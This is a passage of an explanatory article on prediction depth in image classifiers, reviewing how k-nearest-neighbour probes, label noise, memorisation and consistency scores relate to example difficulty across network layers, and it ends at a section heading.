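# Easy Examples in Early Layers, Hard and Mislabelled Ones in Late Layers: What the Evidence Shows About Deep Networks

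## Layers, hidden representations and noisy labels

An image classifier is a neural network that processes a picture through a series of steps, called layers, and returns a class such as "clock" or "plate". A researcher can check after any layer whether the network's eventual answer can already be predicted from the numbers computed so far. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) did this for individual images in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, and reported that the answer could be predicted from early layers for easy images but only from later layers for hard ones.

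Two images from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, illustrate the idea. Both are labelled "clock", and both were used to train a ResNet18, a common type of network. One is a typical photograph of a clock, and its class can be read from the raw pixels at the input. The other is mislabelled, or at least very confusing. The network still outputs "clock" for it because it trained on that label, but "clock" becomes readable only at the output step. Baldock and colleagues showed the same contrast among photographed house numbers labelled "8".

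Baldock and colleagues linked their result to earlier work reporting that early layers generalise while later layers memorise. This can be interpreted to mean that early layers hold general rules and late layers store the exceptions. How far the evidence supports this interpretation depends on what "readable", "mislabelled" and "memorise" mean.

### From pixels to a class

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers $x$, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new one:

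$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

The list $h_l$ is the picture's embedding at layer $l$, which many papers call a "hidden representation". An embedding with only two numbers could be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and pictures with similar embeddings would lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but distance works the same way.

The last layer produces one score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

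$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for clock, plate and bowl become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

Each $f_l$ contains adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes them step by step to raise the probability the network assigns to each picture's recorded label, called the given label. Ordinary training gives the network no information about whether the given label matches the true one. Researchers train on one part of the data, the training split, and hold back another, the validation split, to test the network on pictures that did not influence its weights. Baldock and colleagues held back a random tenth of the images and repeated the training 250 times for each combination of network and dataset, so the same picture was sometimes in the training split and sometimes outside it. A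 mislabelled picture's wrong label affects the weights only when the picture is in the training split. When it is outside, the network will usually predict whatever the picture looks like.

### Reading a layer with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that takes one layer's embeddings as input. If it can separate the classes, an image's class can be identified from that layer. Baldock and colleagues used nearest-neighbour probes, which assign each image the most common label among the training images with the closest embeddings.

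Suppose that at some layer a network represents three pictures of clocks as the points (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and three pictures of plates as (7, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 8). A new picture at (3, 2) has the three clocks as its nearest neighbours, so a vote among them gives "clock". Now suppose a photograph of a plate, mislabelled "clock", is at (7, 6). Its three nearest neighbours are all plates, so the vote gives "plate", although the trained network's final answer is "clock". Every layer moves the points, and by the end the network has separated this picture from the plates, since it outputs "clock". The given label becomes readable at the layer where the vote switches to "clock" for good. Baldock and colleagues use 30 neighbours instead of three, and call the layer from which all the votes match the final answer the prediction depth.

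Probing hidden layers predates the work of Baldock and colleagues. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, which uses only weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, to each layer of a trained network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points, because a probe measures the network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet18, the probes misclassified 99% of held-out ImageNet photographs at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and the error rarely rose in between. These figures are averages over all images, whereas Baldock and colleagues later followed each image separately.

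These error rates fall even though a layer works only with what the previous layer passes on, and so cannot add information about the picture. (Formally, if $X \to Y \to Z$ is a chain in which $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.) Alain and Bengio explained this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognise the lion in time to escape only from the photograph. Similarly, later layers put information about the class into a form that a simple probe can use. Whether information is readable therefore always depends on the tool used to read it. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the questions of whether the information is present, whether a linear probe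 can extract it, and how complex a decoder is needed to extract it.

Some of what a probe finds may also have little to do with the network's training. When Alain and Bengio put probes into a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several such problems, including that a flexible probe can memorise its own training data and then score well for reasons unrelated to the network under study. One check, which Belinkov credits to Hewitt and Liang, is to train the probe on randomised labels as well and see how much better it does on the real ones. A nearest-neighbour probe avoids part of this problem because it has no weights to fit, but it relies on a stored set of labelled training images that the network does not use when it classifies.

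### Wrong labels, found and made

Label noise means that some given labels differ from the true ones. It occurs in every large dataset that people have carefully checked. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious items in ten widely used test sets, then showed each flagged item to five workers. For two very large sets, they showed workers only a sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the given label. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for the ImageNet validation set. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the algorithm didn't flag.

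Natural label errors are more common between similar classes. Northcutt and colleagues note that a tiger is far more likely to be mislabelled as "cheetah" than as "CD player". Many errors are also not simple swaps of one class for another. Of the 2,916 errors they confirmed in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a single better label for only 1,428. In 597 cases, a majority saw both the given class and the proposed one in the picture. Mislabelled and ambiguous images are therefore hard to separate in real data, which complicates any study that compares them.

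Most experiments avoid the problem by adding label noise themselves. The usual method, used in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), is to replace each training label, with probability $p$, with a class drawn uniformly at random, and to keep the new label fixed throughout training. The draw sometimes picks the true class, so with ten classes and $p = 0.4$, about 36% of the labels are wrong, not 40%. The experimenter knows the true label of every altered image, but the errors are less realistic than human ones. A tiger is as likely to be labelled "CD player" as "cheetah", so a randomly mislabelled image usually looks nothing like its given class. Even if a network settles on its answer for such images only in late layers, it may not do so for a tiger that a person mistook for a cheetah.

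Zhang and colleagues designed these experiments to test how much a network can fit when there is nothing to learn, not to study layers. With all CIFAR-10 labels random, a small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 9.78% on the test images, which is about what guessing gives with ten classes. On ImageNet, with over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, even though nobody had tuned its training settings for the task. At intermediate values of $p$, the networks still fitted every corrupted training label in CIFAR-10, but their error on new images rose with the noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still builds its account of the generalisation puzzle on this experiment. The puzzle is that the same networks that can fit pure noise also predict well on new images when the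 labels are real. One possible explanation is that a network fits noise in a part that leaves the general rules intact, and the late layers are an obvious candidate.

### Two senses of memorisation

People often say that the networks in Zhang and colleagues' study "memorised" the random labels. In this loose sense, memorising means fitting labels that follow no rule, and the word describes a whole training run. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Memorization in deep learning* and complained that many papers use the word as a synonym for learning or fitting, with no agreed definition.

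Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the word a stricter sense that applies to single examples. Train a network many times on a dataset $S$, and many times on $S$ with the example $(x_i, y_i)$ taken out. The memorisation score is the difference in how often the trained networks $h$ predict the given label $y_i$:

$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \text{ trained on } S \setminus i}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

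The two clocks can illustrate the score with invented numbers. Suppose networks trained on the typical clock label it "clock" 100% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 99% of the time. Its score is then 0.01. For the mislabelled picture, the figures for its assigned label might be 100% and 3%, giving a score of 0.97. Feldman suggested counting a label as memorised when the score passes a fixed value such as 0.5. By that rule, only the mislabelled picture's label is memorised, although networks trained on both pictures fit both labels perfectly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, still presents this leave-one-out formula as the formal definition.

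If every label is random, the two senses nearly coincide. No other example helps to predict a random label, so with ten classes the second term is about 0.1 and a perfectly fitted example scores about 0.9. With real data the two senses differ, because a network can fit its whole training split while memorising only a minority of it.

Computing the score directly from its definition would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with less computation. They trained 2,000 ImageNet networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and for each image compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. On inspection, the high-scoring images were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual ones, so a high score does not prove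 that a label is wrong.

Feldman argued that the mixture should arise because many datasets contain a long tail of rare types, such as a species of bird that appears in a single photograph. A network must fit that photograph to recognise the next bird of the species. But a single example doesn't show whether it is a rare type, an outlier or a mistake, so a training method that fits the useful single examples will also fit the useless ones. The argument is weaker for a wrong label on a picture that resembles hundreds of correctly labelled ones, because those show the true class. Feldman noted that memorising the wrong label in that case can do harm.

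The formula does not include layers. A score of 0.97 means that the network's label for the picture depends on whether the picture was in the training data, but it does not show which weights are responsible for that dependence. Identifying those weights requires experiments that alter the network.

### Readable early, caused early, less work

Baldock and colleagues wrote in the caption to their first figure that deep models "use fewer layers to (effectively) determine the prediction for easy examples". The word "effectively" leaves it unclear whether they mean that a probe can read the answer from early layers, that the early layers cause the answer, or that the network does less computation on easy images. Their probes test the first claim, and the other two need separate evidence.

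A nearest-neighbour vote correctly classifies a typical clock at the input, before ResNet18 has computed anything, because the pixels of typical clocks resemble each other. Its success there doesn't depend on the network. Belinkov (2021) made the general point that a probe and the network it examines are separately built classifiers, so the success of one doesn't establish what the other relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that a layer can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

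Researchers can test whether an embedding affects a network's output by copying it from one run into another and checking whether the output changes to match. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes. A vision transformer keeps one embedding for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the class token, from which it takes its answer. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy. But when they copied the class token from a two-shape picture into a run on a one-shape picture, the answer changed from 1 to 2 only if they copied it in the final layers. The count was hard to read from the middle-layer embeddings of the shapes themselves, but copying those embeddings did change the answer. Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that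 the middle layers are still updating the class token and so overwrite the copied value.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found an even wider gap in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 80 layers. The model took part in written dialogues with partners at four levels of expertise. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing. Injecting a different level at layer 8 moved the final reading by 1% of the possible amount, while the same kind of injection at layer 36 moved it by 86%. One weakness is that the final reading comes from a probe on the last layer, and probes in the second half of the model did little better than chance. But a second check that used no probe put the transition in about the same place. The study covers only one model and 28 synthetic conversations, and the shape-counting study used a toy task.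 Neither shows that ResNet18 leaves its early clock signal unused, but they do show that being able to read information at a layer isn't enough to conclude that it affects the output from there.

ResNet18 runs every layer on every picture, so a picture of a typical clock takes as much computation as a mislabelled one. The models in *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which make predictions from tables of data, also run every layer on every input, although their predictions on harder tasks settle at later layers on average. Baldock and colleagues drew some of their motivation from early-exit networks, which save computation by stopping partway on easy inputs. But an early-exit network needs a rule for when to stop, and prediction depth cannot serve as that rule because computing it requires the network's final answer.

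## How the layer at which a prediction is settled is measured

Baldock and colleagues compute prediction depth on a trained network. At a series of points from input to output, they store the embeddings and given labels of all the training images, then classify the image under study by the most common label among its 30 nearest neighbours. The prediction depth is the first point where this label matches the network's own answer and keeps matching it at every later point.

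### Where the probes sit

The first probe, numbered 0, reads the raw pixels, and the last reads the softmax's output probabilities. The positions of the probes in between depend on the network. VGG16 is mainly a stack of 13 convolutions, operations that slide small filters across the picture. It has a probe after each convolution, so its depths run from 0 to 14. ResNet18 arranges most of its convolutions in eight blocks and adds each block's input to its output. It has a probe after an initial normalisation step and after each of these additions, so its depths run from 0 to 10. The third network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with seven hidden layers. Its layers are dense, meaning that every number in one layer contributes to every number in the next. It has a probe after each dense step.

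A depth of 5 therefore marks a different amount of processing in each network, so Baldock and colleagues rescale depths to run from 0 to 1 when they plot one network against another. Small shifts in where a probe is placed also affect its accuracy. In VGG16 and the MLP, each convolution or hidden dense step is followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When Baldock and colleagues tried a probe after every operation, the probes just after a ReLU were less accurate than those just before it. They kept the positions before the ReLU, which are better for reading a class early.

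### The formula and a worked example

Write $g_l(x)$ for the label that the probe at layer $l$ gives to image $x$, $\hat{y}(x)$ for the network's final prediction, and $L$ for the last probe. The prediction depth is

$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\, l : g_m(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for every } m \text{ from } l \text{ to } L \,\}.$$

Suppose a network has eight probes, its final answer for some picture is "cat", and the probes read as follows.

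| Probe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | dog | cat | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat |

The depth is 4. Probes 1 and 2 also predict "cat", but they do not count because the prediction returns to "dog" at probe 3. A single close vote can change the depth by several layers. If the 30 neighbours at layer 3 were 15 dogs, 14 cats and one horse, replacing one dog with a cat would change probe 3's prediction to "cat" and lower the depth from 4 to 1.

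The formula also ignores how clear each vote is, so a vote in which all 30 neighbours are cats counts the same as a narrow lead. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which describes a tool for inspecting networks, supplements prediction depth with the k-Disagreeing Neighbours score at each layer. This score is the share of an image's neighbours whose label differs from its own. It would separate a narrow win from a unanimous one, though it compares the neighbours with the image's label and not with the network's answer.

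If the last probe disagrees with the network's output, no layer satisfies the formula and the image gets no depth. Baldock and colleagues found no such images in most of their networks, and fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the rest.

### Agreement with the network, not with the truth

The formula does not use the true label of $x$. If the picture in the example is really a dog, the depth is still 4, and it measures where the wrong prediction settled. Baldock and colleagues considered using the true class instead of the predicted one, but this would have required separate rules for correctly classified and misclassified images, because the last probes almost never predict the true class of a misclassified image. They also considered training networks of different depths without each image in turn, and finding how many layers a network needs to classify the left-out image correctly. This would test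 more directly whether hard images need more layers, but it would take a lot of computation. Networks of different depths also have different biases, so the harder of two images for a shallow network can be the easier one for a deep network.

Because depth is measured against the network's answer, the same image has one depth when the network trained on it and another when it did not. For the photograph of a plate mislabelled "clock", the training depth is the layer from which the prediction stays "clock", while the held-out depth is usually the layer from which it stays "plate". Baldock and colleagues later use both depths to sort hard examples into types.

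### The networks and their accuracy

The study covers four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). For each of the twelve combinations of dataset and network, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 models with a random tenth of the training data held out and 25 models on all of it, or 3,300 models in total. Over the 250 splits, an image is in the validation split about 25 times and in the training split about 225 times. Many of the published graphs plot averages over these runs, so an average depth of 5 in ResNet18 could come from an image that always settles at layer 5, or one that settles at the input in half the runs and at the output in the other half.

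The models reached these accuracies:

| | SVHN | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95% | 93% | 83% | 56% |
| VGG16 | 95% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| MLP | 85% | 90% | 59% | 29% |

The table gives a rough estimate of how often a held-out depth belongs to a wrong prediction. This happens for about one in six CIFAR-10 images and 44% of CIFAR-100 images with ResNet18, and for 71% of CIFAR-100 images with the MLP.

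None of the models used data augmentation, the common practice of training on flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each image. Baldock and colleagues left it out because each kind of augmentation could affect some examples more than others. They did not expect augmentation to change the overall pattern, but they left testing this to later studies. Augmentation usually raises accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some images that settle late in these networks might settle earlier in networks trained with it.

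The first check on the measure was to compare the average depths of four datasets in ResNet18. Fashion MNIST had the smallest, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is the order most people would expect. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because many other measures would put just four datasets in the same order. Also, the predictions for most Fashion MNIST images settle at layer 0, where the vote compares raw pixels, so their depth reflects the dataset rather than anything the network computed.

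### What changes with a different probe

Many earlier studies used linear probes. Baldock and colleagues tried one too, fitting logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities, after each convolution of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. After the first convolution, it already separated the whole training set, reproducing even the wrong labels. With this probe, nearly every training image that the network has fitted would have a depth of about 1, so depth would not distinguish easy images from mislabelled ones.

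The two kinds of probe can disagree about the same embeddings, for example when the three clocks are at (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), the three plates are at (7, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 8), and the plate mislabelled "clock" is at (7, 6). A linear probe can draw the line where the two coordinates add up to 13.5. All three correctly labelled plates have sums of 14 or more, and everything labelled "clock" has a sum of 13 or less, so the probe reproduces all seven given labels. But the three nearest neighbours of the mislabelled picture are still plates, so the vote gives "plate". To change the vote, the network has to move the picture away from the plates and towards the clocks.

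Logistic regression can adjust its decision boundary to fit the training labels, and in a layer with thousands of numbers per image it has thousands of weights to adjust. A k-NN probe has no such weights and predicts a label only when other images with that label are nearby, so it tests whether images of the same class have clustered in that layer.

Baldock and colleagues say they chose k-NN because its accuracy stays lower until the classes have fully clustered. That is a good reason to use it for measuring clustering, but it does not establish that a network makes its decision when the classes cluster. They also cite earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, who found that k-NN, logistic regression and a third kind of probe reach similar accuracies. However, two probes can be equally accurate on average and still disagree about particular images, and prediction depth is measured for each image.

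Another option is to fit the linear probe on some images and test it on others, so that it cannot fit the labels of the test images. Baldock and colleagues also did this, fitting logistic regression to a random half of the data and testing it on the other half. They compared only the accuracies with those of the k-NN probes and did not recompute prediction depth, so it is unclear how many images would keep the same depth with this method.

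"Settled at layer 4" means settled according to a vote among 30 nearest neighbours, and a different probe might have recovered the same answer several layers earlier. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) supports the view that prediction depth is relative to the probe by connecting it theoretically to $\mathcal{V}$-information, which measures how much a chosen family of classifiers can extract about the label. That amount depends on the family, even when the image and the network stay the same.

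The same work used prediction depth to look for spurious features, which occur with a class in one dataset but are not part of what defines it. For example, if one hospital treats most of the patients with a disease, the hospital's marking on its X-rays can be a spurious feature for that disease. In experiments on medical and other images, networks learned harmful features of this kind early in training, and the prediction depths computed at that stage helped to detect them. A prediction can therefore settle in an early layer because the image contains a spurious feature, so a small depth does not guarantee that the object itself was easy to recognise.

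Later studies have kept the idea of a last change of answer but replaced the probe. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) applies the term "prediction depth" to language models, but uses the model's own top prediction at each layer, without any vote among training examples. In *When Does Depth Help?*, the study of models for tabular data, a related measure is called commitment depth, and neighbours enter separately, as a description of the data. For each row of a table, the study divides the distance to the nearest row of another class by the distance to the nearest row of the same class:

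$$r_i = \frac{d(x_i, \mathrm{NN}_{\mathrm{diff}})}{d(x_i, \mathrm{NN}_{\mathrm{same}})}.$$

A value below 1 means that the closest row belongs to another class. The median was 1.52 for the group with the steadiest predictions across layers and 0.81 for a group whose predictions changed more. With k-NN probes, some link of this kind follows from the definition, because the vote at layer 0 counts neighbours in the input. An image surrounded by images of other classes in the input cannot have a depth of 0 unless the network also misclassifies it.

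### The number of neighbours, and whether an image votes on itself

Baldock and colleagues checked the choice of $k = 30$ by repeating the probes with 3 and 10 neighbours in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The accuracies at each layer differed by about as much as they do between two training runs. They claim that the results are insensitive to $k$ "over a wide range", but this check covers only one network and one dataset, and it compares accuracies rather than depths. If changing $k$ makes the vote right for 500 images and wrong for 500 others, the accuracy stays the same while up to 1,000 depths change.

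The value of $k$ also affects the layer at which unusual types of image settle. If only five training images show a certain kind of bird, they can supply at most five of the 30 votes. If their embeddings are far from those of other birds, "bird" will probably lose the vote, and an image of this kind can settle on that label only after the network has moved its embedding closer to those of other birds. With $k = 3$, it might settle in an earlier layer.

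A training image's own embedding is among those stored, so unless the procedure excludes it, the image is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, and casts one vote for its given label. Baldock and colleagues do not say whether they excluded it, and their paper does not link to code. With 30 neighbours the effect would be small, because the image's own vote would replace only the thirtieth neighbour's and could change the outcome only where the given label trails by two votes or fewer. But the vote would always favour the given label, and only training images would get it, so training depths would be slightly smaller relative to held-out ones.

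The check on $k$ suggests, indirectly, that Baldock and colleagues left each image out of its own vote. They plotted training accuracy for $k = 3$ and $k = 30$ and reported only small differences. If images had voted on themselves, training accuracy in the early layers would have been much higher with $k = 3$, because an image would have needed only one of the other two neighbours to share its label.

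### How far the depth depends on the run and the network

A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training images. If the prediction for an image settled at layer 2 with one seed and at layer 9 with another, the depth would reveal little about the image. Baldock and colleagues correlated the depths from different seeds and from different networks, for training and held-out images in all four datasets, and described them as "highly consistent". The depths from VGG16 agreed more closely with those from ResNet18 than with those from the MLP. Baldock and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNet18 and VGG16 both use convolutions, so the same images tend to be difficult for both.

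They present these correlations in graphs and do not discuss their sizes in the text. They do give figures for the correlation between depth and another measure of difficulty, the iteration learned, which is the training step after which the network's prediction for an image no longer changes. For held-out images in VGG16, this correlation was 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.79 on Fashion MNIST, 0.77 on SVHN and 0.70 on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10 test images in VGG16, depth also had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of the output margin, the gap between the network's two highest class scores. Images whose predictions settle in early layers thus tend to be learned early in training and to have a large output margin.

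Correlations of this size may be less remarkable than they look. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of scoring the difficulty of CIFAR-10 training images, mostly over 40 runs of a small network called ResNet-20. The scores included average training loss, the number of times the network forgets an image after learning it, and the iteration learned. Once the scores were averaged over runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6. A single common factor, weighted almost equally across all the scores, accounted for about 85% of their variation. Kwok and colleagues conclude that a new score needs a very high correlation with an old one to count as an especially good substitute, and they name the 2021 study as one whose claims this tempers.

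Kwok and colleagues mention prediction depth in their review of existing scores, but it is not among the ten they list for comparison. One of the ten is the iteration learned, which correlates with prediction depth, so depth probably shares much of the common factor. They also scored only training images, so their finding of a single factor does not contradict the use of separate training and held-out depths. They suggest that the held-out scores in earlier studies may reflect a second shared kind of difficulty.

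Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs and repeated this with five others. Between the two averages, the typical image's rank shifted by 3 to 10% of the dataset's size, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. When the images were split into an easier and a harder half, the two averages disagreed about 5 to 20% of them. Hard images generally varied more between runs than easy ones. If prediction depth behaves the same way, averages over 250 models are fairly reliable, but a single network's depth for a hard image is a noisy measurement.

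Networks that agree closely overall can also differ greatly on some images. Kwok and colleagues tested whether each image's difficulty changed between versions of ResNet and VGG by more than random variation would explain. It did for many images, and those most sensitive to the choice of network looked harder to the eye than the least sensitive. For most of the difficulty scores, the values for just eight sensitive images were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error. The images whose difficulty depends most on the network are therefore often the unusual or confusing ones, whose predictions Baldock and colleagues also report as settling late.

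## Examples settled early: how often they are right and how typical they look

Prediction depth is measured against the network's own answer, so a prediction can settle early and still be wrong. To find out how often early answers are right, Baldock and colleagues took each image and looked at the predictions of many models that had not trained on it.

### Scoring an image by the predictions of many models

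Take $r$ models trained without image $x$, and write $\hat{y}_i(x)$ for the prediction of the $i$-th model and $y$ for the image's given label. The consistency score is the share of models that predict the given label:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i(x) = y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Baldock and colleagues took this score from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. It is close to the second term of Feldman's memorisation formula. So if networks always fit an image when they train on it, and its consistency score is 0.2, its memorisation score is about 0.8.

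A low consistency score can arise because the models scatter over many classes or because they agree on a class other than the given label. To separate these cases, Baldock and colleagues defined the consensus class, which is the class that the largest number of models predict:

$$\hat{y}^*(x) = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i(x) = c].$$

The consensus-consistency is the share of models that predict the consensus class, whether or not it matches the given label:

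$$C^*(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i(x) = \hat{y}^*(x)].$$

Suppose ten models classify three pictures, all with the given label "plate".

| | plate | clock | bowl | cup | Consistency | Consensus class | Consensus-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | plate | 0.7 |
| Picture B | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | clock | 0.7 |
| Picture C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | clock | 0.4 |

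B and C have the same consistency score, although the models mostly agree about B and are divided about C. A and B have the same consensus-consistency, although the consensus matches the given label for A but not for B. If picture B shows a clock that someone mislabelled "plate", the consistency score counts the seven models that predict "clock" as wrong, even though they identified it correctly.

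In the main experiment, each image was in the validation split about 25 times, so the scores are rough. An estimate from 25 models has a standard error of 0.1 when the true share is 0.5. Baldock and colleagues used the same models to choose the consensus class and to count how many predict it, which biases the consensus-consistency upwards. If a training method is equally likely to produce either of two answers, the true value is 0.5, but with 25 models the larger group averages about 0.58. The bias almost disappears when nearly all the models agree, so it mainly inflates agreement on images that divide them. It therefore cannot explain a finding that such images show less agreement. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge the bias and are confident that it does not affect their conclusions.

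### Accuracy and agreement at each depth

Each time an image fell into the validation split, Baldock and colleagues recorded its depth and whether the network's prediction matched the given label. In all four datasets, predictions that settled in earlier layers matched the label more often, and the researchers report the same trend for all three networks.

The trend is a comparison between early and late answers from the same network on the same dataset. It doesn't give a fixed probability that an answer at a given depth is correct. The MLP gets most held-out CIFAR-100 images wrong, so its early answers may be more accurate than its late ones but still mostly wrong.

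Agreement between models also falls with depth. When Baldock and colleagues plotted each image's consensus-consistency against its average depth in the validation split, the images with small average depths all had high agreement. At larger depths the lowest agreement they found was lower, and this lower edge of the plot was close to a straight line. Roughly, it has the form

$$C^*(x) \ge 1 - a\,d(x),$$

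where $d(x)$ is the average depth and $a$ is a slope that varies with the difficulty of the dataset. They call this a linear lower bound. It describes where the points lie in their graphs and does not follow from any theorem. Because it is only a lower bound, it also leaves room for images that settle late in every model and still get the same answer each time. Such images were not the typical case: predictions with a large average depth usually depended more on the seed and on the choice of training images.

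The same pattern appears in the entropy of the predictions, which takes all the classes into account and not only the most common one. If a share $p_c$ of the models predicts class $c$, the entropy is

$$S(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The entropy is 0 when all the models agree, and about 0.80 for picture A, with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the three dissenting models had all predicted "clock", the consensus-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61. Baldock and colleagues found that the average depth puts a linear upper bound on the entropy, so there is little disagreement of any kind about images that settle early.

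These plots use the same models to compute both depth and agreement, so some of the relationship could be specific to those runs. To avoid this problem, Baldock and colleagues trained 25 copies of ResNet18 on each dataset's full training set, measured the depth of each test image in one copy, and computed the consensus-consistency from the other 24. Depth in the single model still predicted how much the others agreed. The 25 models differed only in their seeds, so the test measures sensitivity to the seed, not to the choice of training images.

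This could be useful because one trained network gives some of the information about uncertainty that would otherwise take 24 more training runs. However, the published curves show only the average agreement for all the images at each depth, not how much agreement varies among those images. Depth can predict agreement poorly for single images even when the trend in averages is clear.

### Why right and wrong answers form mirror images

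Baldock and colleagues first plotted depth against the consistency score, not the consensus-consistency. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, points at small depths had scores near 1 or near 0, and the gap between the two groups narrowed as depth increased. The gap had straight edges and was symmetric around a score of 0.5. Baldock and colleagues took the symmetry as a hint that they were missing a concept, which led them to the consensus class.

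The shape follows from the lower bound on agreement. If the consensus class matches the given label, the two scores are equal, so $C(x) = C^*(x) \ge 1 - a\,d(x)$. If it doesn't match, the models that predict the given label must be among those that don't predict the consensus class. Then

$$C(x) \le 1 - C^*(x) \le a\,d(x).$$

The lines $1 - a\,d$ and $a\,d$ are mirror images across $C = \tfrac{1}{2}$. With a made-up slope of $a = 0.05$, an image with an average depth of 2 has a consistency score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. At an average depth of 10, the lines meet at 0.5, so no score is ruled out.

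Baldock and colleagues plotted images with a correct consensus separately from those with a wrong consensus, and each group showed one half of the pattern. The images with a correct consensus lay above the rising-difficulty line. Those with a wrong consensus lay below the line's reflection at small depths, and at large depths they had low consistency scores and scattered predictions.

The formulas also imply that accuracy cannot exceed agreement. No class gets more predictions than the consensus class, so $C(x) \le C^*(x)$. If the most common answer gets 40% of the predictions, at most 40% of the models can be right. Higher agreement raises this limit, but the shared answer can still be wrong. A small depth is therefore evidence that other models would give the same answer. It is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that shared answers are usually right on that dataset.

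### Early answers that are wrong every time

In nearly every model, some held-out images settle early on a class that does not match their given label. For ResNet18, these must be a minority of the early-settled images, because the model classifies more than half of the held-out images correctly in every dataset and is more accurate than its average at small depths. Retraining with a new seed would usually produce the same wrong answer, and neither a small depth nor agreement among a large group of models can be used to detect these errors.

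This group can include images that look like members of another class, images with a background or marking that usually goes with another class, and images that the network classifies correctly but whose labels are wrong. If label errors are about as common in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images as Northcutt and colleagues found them to be in the test images, they account for only a small part of ResNet18's mistakes. They could make up a much larger share of the early mistakes, since a clear photograph with a wrong label is the kind of image on which models would agree.

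### What the displayed images can show

Baldock and colleagues also claim that early-settled images look like typical members of their class. Part of their evidence is the figure that contrasts ordinary clocks and "8"s from one end of the scale with confusing ones from the other. A later figure of CIFAR-10 birds is better evidence, because a fixed rule picked the images by their depths. There, the birds with low depths in both the training and validation splits are mostly small garden birds.

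The contrast is easy to see, but these figures cover only a handful of classes and the extremes of the scale, so they do not show whether images that settle at layer 3 look more typical than those that settle at layer 6. Baldock and colleagues also knew where each image had settled when they described it. A stronger test would have people rate how typical each image looks, with images from every depth shown in random order.

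At the input, the measure itself also partly selects for images that resemble others. An image settles there only if its nearest neighbours in raw pixels already give the network's answer, so we would expect it to look ordinary. This applies less directly at later layers, where the distances depend on what the network has learned.

### What the ranking of datasets can show

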